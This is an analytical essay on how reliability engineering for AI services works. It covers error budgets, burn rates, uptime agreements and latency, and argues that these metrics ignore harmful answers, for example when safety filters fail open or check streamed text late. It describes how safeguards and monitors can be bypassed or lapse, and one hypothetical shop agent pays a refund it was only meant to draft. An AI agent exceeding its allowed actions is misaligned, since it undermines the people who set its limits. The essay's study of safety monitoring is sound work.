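# Why reliability metrics for AI services do not register harm, and how they could

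## What reliability engineers measure, and what harm means in an AI service

Companies use reliability metrics to judge whether an online service is up, fast and free of technical errors. Those that offer AI models over the internet, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, use these metrics as any web company does. For each request, monitoring software records how long the model took to answer and whether the request succeeded. The same companies also try to find out whether their models hurt anyone or help one person hurt another. Mostly different employees do that work, and they have their own vocabulary. Some of their terms, including "quality" and even "reliability", mean something else to the engineers.

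The engineers' terms come from site reliability engineering, or SRE, a practice that began at Google. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who took charge of a production team there in 2003, describes it in the *Introduction* to Google's SRE handbook as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". Engineers write software to do the work that administrators once did by hand. Treynor Sloss (2017), in *Tenets of SRE*, lists an SRE team's responsibilities: availability, latency (how long a response takes), performance, efficiency, change management, monitoring, emergency response and capacity planning. The handbook is about ten years old, and Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) completely rewrote it for *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, published in October, but the basic definitions have lasted. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* page, which advertises the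 new edition, still refers readers to the older chapters for them.

### Indicators, objectives and agreements

A service level indicator (SLI) measures one aspect of a service. Google's *Service Level Objectives* allows any carefully defined quantity, such as requests per second. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the later companion workbook, recommends a narrower form, the number of good events divided by the number of valid events. This ratio ranges from 0%, when nothing works, to 100%, when nothing is broken.

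Everything then depends on what makes an event good. Google's worked example is a mobile game, and its test is the HTTP status code, the three-digit number that a web server attaches to every response. Codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server failed, and those responses count as bad. All others count as good. A latency indicator applies a different test, for instance whether the response arrived within 100 milliseconds. (A language model that streams its answer usually needs more than one clock, since the first word and the last can be many seconds apart.)

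Engineers can take the same measurement in several places, and the choice affects what they see. A server's own log omits requests that never reached the server. The load balancer, the machine that spreads incoming traffic over many servers, is a little closer to the user. Test requests sent from outside detect network failures but may miss a fault that affects only some customers. Code inside the user's browser or app measures the user's experience most accurately but takes the most work to build.

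A service level objective (SLO) is the internal target for an indicator over a period, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. Treynor Sloss treats the choice of number as more a product question than a technical one, because it depends on how much unavailability users will tolerate and what alternatives they have. According to Google's *How SRE Relates to DevOps*, the product team and the reliability team pick the target together. Google advises setting only enough objectives to cover the service, and dropping any that never helps someone win an argument about priorities.

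A service level agreement (SLA) is a promise to customers that carries a consequence, usually a credit or a refund, if the company misses it. People often say "SLA" when they mean an objective. By Google's test, a target is an objective if missing it has no explicit consequence. Google Search, for example, has no SLA with the public. Business and legal staff choose the penalties, and reliability engineers advise them on how likely a miss is. The internal objective is often stricter than the figure in the contract, which gives engineers time to repair a chronic problem before customers can see it.

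### Error budgets and burn rates

No service meets a target of 100%, and Treynor Sloss argues that almost none should try. He makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. For ordinary software, the user's own laptop, home network and power supply fail far more often than 0.001% of the time, so nobody would notice the last fraction of a percent. The error budget is the amount of failure that an objective permits:

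error budget = 100% − objective

An objective of 99.9% leaves a budget of 0.1%. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. A service that receives one billion requests in that time may fail one million of them. The two figures agree only when traffic is even. A 43-minute outage at the busiest time of day fails more than a million requests. A fault that affects one request in ten can last 432 minutes, just over seven hours, before it uses up the same budget.

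The team is supposed to use its error budget. Roughly 70% of outages at Google result from changes to a running system, so every new release puts some of the budget at risk. While budget remains, developers may ship quickly. Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a team that has used up its budget halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its objective. If a single incident uses more than 20% of a four-week budget, the team must also write a postmortem, which explains what went wrong and includes at least one top-priority repair. Google warns that without some such commitment, an objective is only another number in a report.

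Burn rate is the speed at which a service uses its budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines it relative to the objective, so that a rate of 1 exhausts the budget exactly at the end of the period:

burn rate = observed error rate ÷ error budget

share of budget used = burn rate × (time elapsed ÷ length of period)

For an objective of 99.9% over 30 days, this gives:

| Burn rate | Share of requests failing | Time until the budget is gone |
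|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30 days |
| 2 | 0.2% | 15 days |
| 10 | 1% | 3 days |
| 14.4 | 1.44% | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 100% | 43 minutes |

A burn rate of 14.4 is one of Google's suggested thresholds for waking an engineer. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so one hour at that rate uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2%, of the budget. In the service with a billion requests, evenly spread, that hour brings about 1.39 million requests and 20,000 failures, which is 2% of the permitted million. Google also suggests waking someone when a service uses 5% of its budget in six hours (a burn rate of 6). For 10% over three days (a burn rate of 1), it suggests only a ticket for the next working day.

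The method works less well when events are few. Google gives the example of a service that receives ten requests an hour. With an error budget of 0.1%, the service can fail about seven requests in 30 days, so one failure consumes 13.9% of the budget. The chapter puts the burn rate for that hour at 1,000, but a 10% error rate divided by a 0.1% budget is 100. A burn rate of 100 is still well above the threshold for an alert, so an engineer may be woken by a single failed request with no significant cause.

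### The path of a request

Suppose an insurance company's app sends a customer's question to a model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes what happens to the request. The company has since renamed its filters "guardrails".

The input check comes first. Classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into categories, score the prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each on a four-step scale from safe to high. Optional classifiers check for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. If the prompt scores above the current threshold, the app receives an error instead of an answer. The error has status code 400, which marks a problem with the request.

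Otherwise the model writes its answer, and the classifiers score that too. When they filter an answer, the response carries the ordinary success code, 200, and a label inside it gives the content filter as the reason the text stopped. If the app has asked for streaming, the service sends the answer in segments as they become ready and stops when the filter detects something, by which time the customer may have read the beginning. These checks run while the customer waits, and they can be slow or break down themselves. The designers have to decide whether a broken check should fail open, letting requests through unexamined, or fail closed, refusing them.

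A slower examination begins after the customer has the answer. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes how the classifiers' scores feed into a search for patterns across a customer's use of the service. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security* says that if the search finds signs of abuse, the system may select a sample of that customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample by default, and authorised employees also review it where necessary. Some business customers get permission to turn off the human review and the storage that goes with it.

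Other providers have similar arrangements. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* system card, a safety document for a voice model, describes checks on both what the user says and what the model generates. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card distinguishes online monitoring from offline. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one technique for the later stage. Software summarises each conversation, then analyses the summaries from one account together, which can expose an influence campaign whose individual messages look harmless.

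The two groups of staff take their measurements at different points along this path:

| Point on the path | Reliability measurements | Safety measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the load balancer | Number of requests; start of the clock | None |
| Input check | Time the check takes; its technical errors | Category and severity of the prompt; prompts blocked |
| Model | Time to generate; server errors; load | Usually none |
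| Output check | Time the check takes; its technical errors | Category and severity of the answer; answers filtered |
| Delivery to the user | Status code; total time | Complaints and abuse reports |
| Later review of logs | Success rate against the objective; budget left | Patterns of use; reviewers' verdicts; estimates of prevalence |

Prevalence, in the last row, is the share of all traffic that is harmful or against the rules, including whatever no detector caught.

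### Harm and its neighbours

Harm means injury or loss, to a user or anyone else, that the service contributed to. It need not be physical. Anthropic also considers psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to individual autonomy, when it writes its rules. Harm can also occur when nobody has done wrong. For example, a man with a kidney disease might ask a chatbot how to eat less salt but not mention his disease. If it suggests a potassium-based salt substitute, which is common advice, the potassium could build up in his blood and put him in hospital. The service would have contributed to his injury, even though his question was innocent and the answer broke none of the provider's rules.

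A policy violation is a request, an answer or a pattern of use that breaks the provider's written rules, whether or not it hurts anyone. Suppose a provider requires every business using its model to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and a small travel agency leaves the notice off its website for a week. The agency has violated the policy, but nobody is worse off, because the customers got good advice about trains and none of them would have minded the missing notice.

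Misuse is the deliberate use of a working service for a harmful or forbidden purpose. A fraudster who has a model write emails in a bank's name is misusing it, and the emails get better as the model works better. A malfunction is a fault in the system's own behaviour. Suppose a shop sets up an AI agent to draft refunds for a clerk to approve, and the agent pays a refund itself. The customer was owed the money, so no one lost anything, but the agent still malfunctioned because it did something its designers meant to rule out.

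This division between misuse and malfunction is common in writing on AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, has separate chapters on malicious use and malfunctions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises malfunctions as cases where AI systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters. The report lists "reliability challenges" under malfunctions, so "reliability" there refers to how an AI system behaves rather than to uptime. Another chapter covers systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, which no single request could cause.

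Poor quality is the mildest of the five. A student asks for a summary of a novel and gets a flat one that leaves out the subplot. The model has done roughly what its makers built it to do, but not well, and the student asks again. Reliability engineers use the word "quality" more narrowly. In Google's scheme, a quality indicator is the share of responses that a service delivered in full. When a component is overloaded or down, the service may deliver a reduced version instead. For example, when the mobile game's user database fails, the game still runs but shows generic pictures in place of the players' own.

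More than one of the five terms can apply to the same event, because they concern different things: what happened to people, what the rules forbid, what the user intended, what the designers intended, and how useful the answer was. If a filter stops the fraudster's first request, there has been misuse and a violation but no harm. If the emails go out and a pensioner sends money, there has been harm as well. The model may also have malfunctioned, since its developer presumably trained it to refuse to write fraudulent emails. But if the fraudster had asked for sample emails to train bank staff, a model working as intended might still have written them.

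### Who is responsible for what

Reliability teams keep the service running, while others are generally responsible for the content of its answers. Google recommends that every system track correctness, meaning whether it returned the right answer, but adds that this is "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet", because correctness tends to depend more on a system's data than on its infrastructure. The advice predates today's language models and uses a search engine for Shakespeare's works as its running example.

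Trust-and-safety teams, under various names, are responsible for the content of AI services. Anthropic's is the Safeguards team, which includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the usage policy, advises on training, tests models before release, runs classifiers on live traffic, and warns or bans accounts. The classifiers involve both safety and reliability work, because safety staff decide what they should catch, but they are also production software. Anthropic describes the difficulty of processing trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) while limiting both the computation required and the number of interventions against harmless conversations.

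The teams also differ in how far they trust automation to make judgments. For reliability work, Treynor Sloss holds that software should do all the interpreting and alert a person only when that person needs to act. At OpenAI, automated systems flag conversations that may involve violence, but trained reviewers then read each one in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour, because a detector can pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the reviewers may dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user, and the company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people.

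## How uptime and latency targets set priorities in AI serving

Reliability engineers had to add new measurements when they began serving language models, because a model produces its answer one token at a time.

### Latency, throughput and goodput

Griffith and Furino (2025), in *Dashboards & Dragons*, a talk about the AI platform at the financial data company Bloomberg, divide the wait into parts. Time to first token is the delay before any of the answer appears. Inter-token latency, which many engineers call time per output token, is the gap between one token and the next. Total latency runs from the request to the last token:

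total latency = time to first token + (number of tokens − 1) × time per output token

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens. The first arrives after 0.5 seconds and each of the others 20 milliseconds after the one before. The total is 0.5 + 999 × 0.02, or about 20.5 seconds. Almost all of that time comes after the first token, but a person can start reading after half a second, and 50 tokens a second is faster than anyone reads. For a chatbot, then, the first token matters most. A program that needs the complete answer before it can act has to wait the full 20 seconds. (A safety check that must finish before the first token adds its own time to the half-second.)

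Throughput is the number of tokens or requests a system completes per second across all its users. Raising it often increases latency. The processors that run language models are most efficient when they handle many requests at once, so an operator can raise throughput by enlarging each batch, but beyond some point larger batches make every user's tokens arrive more slowly.

Goodput is the number of requests per second that a server completes within their latency targets. If a server completes 100 requests per second and 80 of them meet the targets for both the first token and the later ones, its throughput is 100 and its goodput is 80. If larger batches raise throughput to 120 but only 60 requests meet the targets, goodput falls to 60. Only timing determines whether a completed request counts, so a wrong or dangerous answer that meets the targets counts as much as a correct and safe one.

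### What providers promise

OpenAI charges a premium for a faster service called Fast mode. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a 99.9% uptime agreement for every model in the mode, including the new GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the older models also have a speed agreement, which for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 80 tokens per second, 99% of the time. The GPT-6 models have no speed agreement. Footnotes in the Swedish edition, OpenAI's *Prioritetsbearbetning för API-kunder*, restrict both kinds of agreement to Enterprise customers.

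The Fast mode page does not define downtime or include a scale of credits. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that uses the mode's former name, a customer complained that buyers could not check the promised speed because neither the API's responses nor the usage dashboard showed it in detail. An OpenAI employee replied that a latency agreement depends on the type of contract and is typically for larger customers. In mid-2026, OpenAI's help page *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* still described published agreements as something the company was working towards.

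Anthropic offers less, with only "best-effort availability" and no uptime figure for its standard tier, according to its *Service tiers* page. A Priority Tier targets 99.5% uptime, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and it excludes many of the newer models. The page mentions no credits for either tier.

The large cloud companies publish fuller terms. The current version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* dates from June 2026. Microsoft (2025) covers the models it sells through Azure in the December 2025 edition of a long agreement for all its online services. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers Amazon's service for running models from several developers, was still in effect in August 2026.

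| Provider | Monthly uptime target | How it measures failure | Credit, as a share of the monthly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 99.5% | Minutes in which more than 5% of valid requests return a 5XX code, if this lasts at least five minutes in a row | 10% below 99.5%; 25% below 99%; 50% below 95% |
| Microsoft | 99.9% | Share of requests that return an error code, such as 5XX, averaged over every minute | 10% below 99.9%; 25% below 99% |
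| AWS | 99.9% | Share of requests that return a 500 error code, averaged over five-minute intervals | 10% below 99.9%; 25% below 99%; 100% below 95% |

How each company defines uptime matters as much as its percentage target. With steady traffic, a complete four-hour outage in a 30-day month reduces uptime to 99.44%, and all three companies would owe 10%. If a fault instead made 4% of requests fail all month, Microsoft and AWS would calculate 96% uptime and owe 25%. Google would owe nothing, because the error rate never passed 5%. Google's target for models it designates for "shorter availability" is only 95%, which permits 36 hours of downtime a month.

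Customers have to claim the credit themselves and supply evidence. Google wants log files within 30 days, and AWS only considers requests with "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line. AWS also excludes failures caused by software that makes a model crash repeatedly.

The speed agreements also allow many slow responses. Google promises that certain Gemini 2.5 models will exceed a set speed in 99% of five-minute intervals. Thirty days contain 8,640 such intervals, so 86 of them, about seven hours, can be too slow before Google owes anything. Google judges each interval by its median request, so nearly half the requests in a passing interval can also be too slow. Timing starts at the first token of the visible answer, so a model could reason for a minute beforehand and still meet the target. Microsoft also leaves out the wait for the first token. In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Priority processing*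 listed a target of 100 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, twice the figure given by OpenAI, the model's developer.

### Credits for harmful answers and missed checks

None of these agreements provides a credit for a harmful answer or for a safety check that missed something. The three cloud companies pay only for error codes and slow tokens, and a harmful answer normally arrives with the success code, 200. Google counts only responses with that code towards its speed target, so a dangerous answer that arrives quickly helps Google to meet it. (The agreements do not settle whether a customer could recover money for harm in some other way.)

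The contracts do leave providers free to enforce their rules against misuse without having to compensate customers. Google excludes errors that result from abuse, Microsoft excludes its own throttling of suspected abusers, and AWS excludes the suspension of an account under its terms. But a filter that breaks and refuses legitimate requests can add to downtime. According to an incident report reproduced in *Google Cloud incident*, from the outage tracker Pingoru, a faulty change to the safety filter for all Gemini models caused nearly two hours of errors, some of them with code 503, which counts towards downtime.

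Microsoft's agreement also shows that a company can compensate customers when its checks fail. In an appendix about its business email service, Microsoft offers a credit of 25% of the monthly fee if a known virus gets past the filter and causes an infection. It promises to detect 99% of incoming spam, measured daily, and offers the same credit if it falls short for more than a quarter of the month. Customers can also claim 25% if the filter wrongly marks more than one message in 250,000 as spam, or the whole fee if it wrongly marks more than one in 100.

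These promises depend on narrow definitions. A virus is "known" only if widely used commercial scanners can detect it, and phishing does not count as a virus. For spam, customers must accept that classification is subjective and that Microsoft will estimate the detection rate in good faith. An AI provider could probably write a similar promise for a fixed list of forbidden outputs. Writing one for bad medical advice would be much harder, because reviewers may disagree about the answer and the harm depends on who asked.

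### Uptime in 2026

Anthropic's services missed the usual 99.9% uptime target by a wide margin for much of the year, though they improved. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the Claude API at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, equivalent to roughly 20 hours of disruption, and called that substandard for business services. On its status page, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% for the API and 98.82% for the chat service, claude.ai, over the 90 days to 10 June. By 26 August, these figures had risen to 99.46% and 99.36%. The API figure is equivalent to about 12 hours of outage in 90 days, while a 99.5% target would have allowed just under 11.

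OpenAI (2026) reported much higher figures for December 2025 to March 2026: 99.99% for its APIs and 99.91% for ChatGPT. But on 25 July, The Next Web (2026) reported the company's fourth disruption in four days, which affected the APIs, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex at once. The two companies' percentages are a poor basis for ranking them because they cover different months. OpenAI also averages over all customer tiers, models and types of error, so an outage of one model can have little effect on the total.

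Status pages also show what a company treats as an incident. Between 3 and 17 November, Anthropic (2026) listed model errors, failed logins, delayed purchases, broken connections to Microsoft 365 and an assistant that could not join calls. One entry was for four minutes of overload on two models, but none was for a harmful answer. This is to be expected, since the page is meant to tell customers whether the service works. Harm may still have occurred, and people at Anthropic may have been dealing with it.

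### How a budget becomes a priority

Some priorities are built into the service itself. Anthropic processes Priority Tier requests ahead of all others, so when capacity is short, a marketing firm with an old Priority Tier contract gets its answer before a nurse on the standard tier. At Bloomberg, Griffith and Furino put requests from users of a live product first, then those from internal users, then batch jobs. Neither ranking depends on how much damage a bad answer could do.

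The internal objective and its error budget determine staff priorities. Two documents together show how this happens, though neither is about an AI laboratory. Thurgood wrote Google's example policy for an imaginary mobile game. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* describes a working system at GitLab, which hosts code for software developers.

First, someone has to approve the target. Thurgood's policy lists its author, reviewer and approver, and a date one year later for revisiting it. At GitLab, the infrastructure department sets an availability target of 99.95%, which allows 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. Product managers are responsible for how much of that time their features use.

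GitLab's software assigns each failed or slow request to a feature, and therefore to the group of developers who own that feature. Every group gets the same 20-minute budget, regardless of its size or number of features. A web request that ends in a 500 code uses some of this budget, but a problem that an engineer only records in a log does not.

Burn rate determines whether the engineer on call gets an alert. Griffith and Furino's sample objective requires 99.9% of requests to produce a first token within 500 milliseconds over a rolling day, so a service with a million requests a day may be late for 1,000 of them. If overload delays 2% of first tokens, the burn rate is 20 and a full day's budget lasts 72 minutes. This burn rate is above Google's threshold of 14.4, so the engineer would be alerted, even at night. Griffith and Furino recommend setting separate thresholds for live and development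 systems and ranking alerts so that engineers don't tire of them.

Teams address slower problems when they plan their work. A GitLab group that stays within its 20-minute budget doesn't have to take further action. If it exceeds the budget, it must commit to reliability work and make new features secondary. After three consecutive months over budget, the feature goes on the agenda of a management meeting, and the company may restrict its development further.

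GitLab also recommends first repairing the part of the site that accounts for the most slow requests, even if another part is slow for a much larger share of its requests. In its example, one part is slow for 500 of 1,000 requests and another for 9,000 of 99,000, and GitLab would start with the second. This makes sense when every failure delays a user by a few seconds. It would be a bad rule when some failures are much more severe than others, which is one difficulty in adapting such a policy to harm.

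Finally, a missed objective can stop releases. Under Thurgood's policy, developers who normally release new server code every day have to stop. During the freeze, the team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural error used up the budget. If the cause was a company-wide network failure, or load tests that should never have counted, the team may keep developing features but still can't release them. The team must also work on reliability if errors that the metrics failed to count would have pushed the service below its objective.

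Managers can override the rules, but they have to do so openly. Under Thurgood's policy, disputes about the budget go to the chief technology officer. At GitLab, an exception needs approval from a product director and a senior infrastructure manager, and the company publishes it with a reason and a review date. GitLab lowered one group's target to 99.79%, a budget of about 85 minutes every 28 days, while the group worked on the site's long-term capacity. That exception had a review date of 30 April 2026.

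### Whether budgets direct effort

These error budget rules are the best evidence for the claim that engineers get assigned to problems that have a budget. Their stated purpose is to direct effort. Thurgood calls the error budget "a control mechanism for diverting attention to stability". At GitLab, more than 20 minutes of failure is enough to change a group's plans for the month. Harmful answers don't count toward those minutes, so no number of them will lead to engineers being assigned through this mechanism to prevent them.

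The same documents show that work can get priority without an error budget. Thurgood exempts security fixes from the freeze, and GitLab tells its developers to keep working on security issues alongside their reliability commitments. Neither policy gives security an error budget, but security has its own system of priorities, and managers accept that it can interrupt other work. Harm prevention could have the same standing at an AI company. The claim is too strong if it means that only error budgets attract engineers. Neither document gives staff numbers that would show how much difference a budget makes.

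A more direct objection is that AI laboratories also hold up launches for safety tests, which can delay a product far longer than a four-week error budget would. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes Anthropic's tests. Before a release, staff check whether the model follows the usage policy on subjects such as self-harm and child exploitation, using plain violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. With outside partners, they test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. They also check for political and other bias. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help spammers, and before the launch it added ways to detect such use and to switch the tool off for suspect accounts.

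So safety can take precedence over a release date, and at that stage safety staff may have more power than reliability engineers. But a launch test covers one version of a model at one time, with prompts the testers thought of. If they try 10,000 prompts and get no harmful answers, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is still about 3 in 10,000, even if the prompts were a random sample of real use. In a service with a billion requests a month, that would be 300,000 harmful answers a month. The real number may well be much lower, since testers choose difficult prompts and most users ask ordinary questions, but the test cannot show how much lower.

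Much of what can go wrong happens after launch. Someone may discover a new jailbreak, a business customer may connect the model to tools the testers never saw, or a fraudster may spread one job over fifty accounts. An engineer may change a filter's settings between model releases, so that it stops catching what it caught in the test. A reliability team working under a policy like Thurgood's already has a rule for stopping releases. But if the staff who run the live safeguards see harmful answers increasing six weeks after a launch, even a large and fast team has to persuade someone to stop further releases, unless the company has already written a rule for that case.

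## What happens to a safety filter that is slow or down

In June 2026, Microsoft estimated that its safety filters add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run a check. If a service aims to produce the first token within 500 milliseconds, as in Griffith and Furino's example, checking the prompt takes a tenth to a fifth of that time.

Agents need more checks than chatbots do. Microsoft lets customers check the user's request, every tool call, every tool result, and the final answer. An agent that makes ten tool calls one after another could go through 22 checks, which would add 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. For services with heavy traffic, Microsoft recommends starting with only the essential controls and watching the effect on latency. Customers have to decide which controls are essential.

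### Checking text before or after the user sees it

Streaming sharpens the conflict, because the user expects to read the beginning of an answer before the model has written the end. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to filter such an answer. In buffered streaming, the default, the service holds back each block of text until the classifiers have approved it, then releases it. In asynchronous filtering, which customers can choose instead, the service releases every token immediately while the classifiers check the text already sent. If they find a violation, the service stops the stream, but the user already has the offending passage.

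Suppose a model takes half a second to produce its first token and then writes 50 tokens a second. If the service buffers 100 tokens and needs 0.1 seconds to check them, the user sees nothing for about 2.6 seconds. With asynchronous filtering, the wait is half a second. A 1,000-token answer finishes at about the same time either way, but time to first token, measured on the user's screen, improves about fivefold.

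Microsoft tells customers that this speed is a trade-off against safety, and that users may see harmful text that the default would have blocked. It guarantees a signal only within about 1,000 characters of the violating text (roughly 170 English words, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second). In Microsoft's sample exchange, someone asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter for copyrighted material stops the answer after the service has sent about 990 characters. The app can then remove the text from the screen, as Microsoft recommends, but this does not help if another program has already acted on the text. Microsoft also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims, might not cover text that the filter catches late.

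Amazon offers the same choice and also buffers by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that asynchronous responses may contain inappropriate content until the scan is complete. In asynchronous mode, the filter also cannot mask sensitive information such as a customer's phone number. OpenAI publishes a guardrails toolkit that developers can add to their own apps. By default, the toolkit finishes all its checks before it shows any output. Developers can choose streaming instead, which OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels "Fast but Less Safe".

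All three companies made the slower, safer mode the default, which is some evidence that companies do not always put speed first. But Microsoft has made the faster mode much easier to get. When *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) introduced the asynchronous filter, only "approved, trusted customers" with certain kinds of product could use it. By April 2026, any customer could turn it on. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting guide for developers, lists switching to it among the fixes users have reported for text that arrives slowly and in big chunks. The guide also suggests a function that evens out the flow of text within the app without changing the filter.

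### Failing open and failing closed

A filter can stop working, or take so long that the service stops waiting for it. The service must then either fail open, which means answering without the check, or fail closed, which means not answering. Designers of electric door locks face the same choice for power cuts, when a fire exit should unlock but a bank vault should stay locked.

Microsoft's Azure filter fails open, meaning that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The answer arrives with status code 200. The response contains an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for. Microsoft gave the same rule in its 2024 documentation, *Content filtering*, and the rule still stood in April 2026. Microsoft neither repeats nor withdraws it in a newer overview of its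 guardrails, from June.

A filter that does not respond in time has the same effect as a broken one. A short time limit keeps latency low, but it lets more answers go out unchecked when the filter is overloaded.

Google's Model Armor, an optional filter for Gemini models on its cloud platform, also fails open. As of October 2026, Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or does not operate in that region. Google acknowledges that this can occasionally let unscreened prompts or responses through, and describes the integration as "built for high availability". A configuration mistake, such as naming a filter template that does not exist in the region, instead causes the request to fail.

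Google's filters do not always fail open, however. The built-in safety filter caused the Gemini errors that Pingoru recorded.

A customer may not notice that Model Armor skipped a check. Promptfoo's guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that a successful answer does not prove the screening ran. It advises customers to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from clean results.

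OpenAI's toolkit could mislead a developer in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the toolkit by default reports a guardrail that fails to run as not triggered, the same result it gives for harmless text. A developer who counted only those results would record failed checks as checks that found nothing. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", which a developer could easily take to mean that the toolkit blocks unchecked text. To get an error instead, the developer has to switch on "Fail-Secure Mode".

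MuleSoft, which sells a gateway that companies place between their apps and the models they use, chose the opposite default. According to MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, the gateway sends text to Amazon's filter, waits up to five seconds for a result, and refuses the request with status code 503 if none comes. Customers can make it fail open instead, and MuleSoft gives sample settings for this under the heading "High Availability". Even with the strict setting, the gateway does not check streamed answers. API7, which documents a similar gateway, tells customers to fail closed when strict enforcement matters more to them than availability.

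A filter can be unavailable to one customer while it works for everyone else. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of 1,500 calls a minute on one of its guardrail services, and AWS may reject a sudden burst even below that limit. AWS advises customers to smooth out their traffic and to retry after increasing delays. Each retry makes the user wait longer, so developers have the most reason to skip the check when traffic is heaviest.

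These products are all for business customers and developers, so their defaults are not evidence of how OpenAI or Google handles a broken safeguard in its own chat app.

### One outage under both rules

Suppose a service has an availability objective of 99.9% over 30 days and receives a billion requests, spread evenly over that period. Its safety filter is down for 43.2 minutes, and nothing else goes wrong. About a million requests arrive while the filter is down.

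| | Filter fails open | Filter fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| What users receive | Unchecked answers, code 200 | Refusals, code 503 |
| Availability for the month | 100% | 99.9% |
| Error budget used | None | All of it |
| Burn rate during the outage | 0 | 1,000 |
| Unchecked answers | 1,000,000 | 0 |

If the filter fails closed, the burn-rate alert pages an engineer within minutes, and Google's example policy requires the team to write a postmortem. One more failed request that month would put the service below its objective and stop releases. The company may also owe some customers credits for downtime.

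If the filter fails open, the same fault sets off none of this. Latency may even improve, because the service no longer spends 50 to 100 milliseconds on each check (unless it waits for every check to time out). An engineer whose only targets were availability and latency would therefore choose to fail open. If the filter would have correctly stopped one answer in 10,000, about 100 harmful answers reach users, and measured availability is still 100%.

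The effect on the error budget depends on which status code the service sends. If it failed closed with code 400, as Azure does when it blocks a prompt, the million refusals would pass Google's basic availability test and use none of the budget either. That would remove the reason to fail open, but only by hiding the outage from the engineers who are supposed to repair it. A separate target for the share of traffic that the filter checks would be a better remedy because it would reveal the outage.

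It is harder to show that companies fail open because of this incentive. MuleSoft and Google connect failing open with availability, using the phrases "High Availability" and "built for high availability", but neither company describes an error budget forcing the decision. MuleSoft's gateway also fails closed by default, although its customers presumably care about uptime too. Most likely, availability targets encourage companies to fail open, but a company can still choose not to.

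### What a working filter costs

Filters cost money and refuse some harmless requests even when nothing is broken. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, for classifiers that detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first practical version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also reports that the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations, though this increase was not statistically significant.

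The researchers called that overhead practical in 2025. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same overhead had limited how far the company could deploy the system. They tried three new designs. The first was a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which made the checks use about 50% more computation. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the larger one examined only suspicious exchanges. In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

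| Design | Reported cost | Approximate share of the model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% overhead | 24% |
| Question and answer together | About 50% more than the original | 36% |
| Small classifier first, large one second | 5.4 times cheaper than the previous design | 7% |
| Probe first, stronger check second | Over 40 times cheaper than the second design | 1% |

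The shares for the second and third designs are rough calculations from the reported ratios, because the researchers tested the designs with different Claude models. The last figure agrees with Anthropic's estimate of about 1%.

Most of the reduction in compute in the third design comes from newer, more efficient classifiers, which alone cut the compute for the larger check to a third. The rest comes from using the larger check less. The small classifier needs about a third as much compute as the large one and runs on everything, while the large one runs on about 10% of traffic. For every 100 exchanges, the small classifier uses about as much compute as 33 large checks, and the large one adds 10 more. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total, which is why replacing it with a probe reduced compute so much.

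The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial alongside the live service. At a billion requests a month, that would be 500,000 flagged requests, down from 3.8 million at the earlier rate of 0.38%. Some of the 500,000 would deserve to be stopped. A 99.9% objective allows a million technical failures in the same month, so even a very good filter can block a number of requests comparable to an outage without using any of the error budget.

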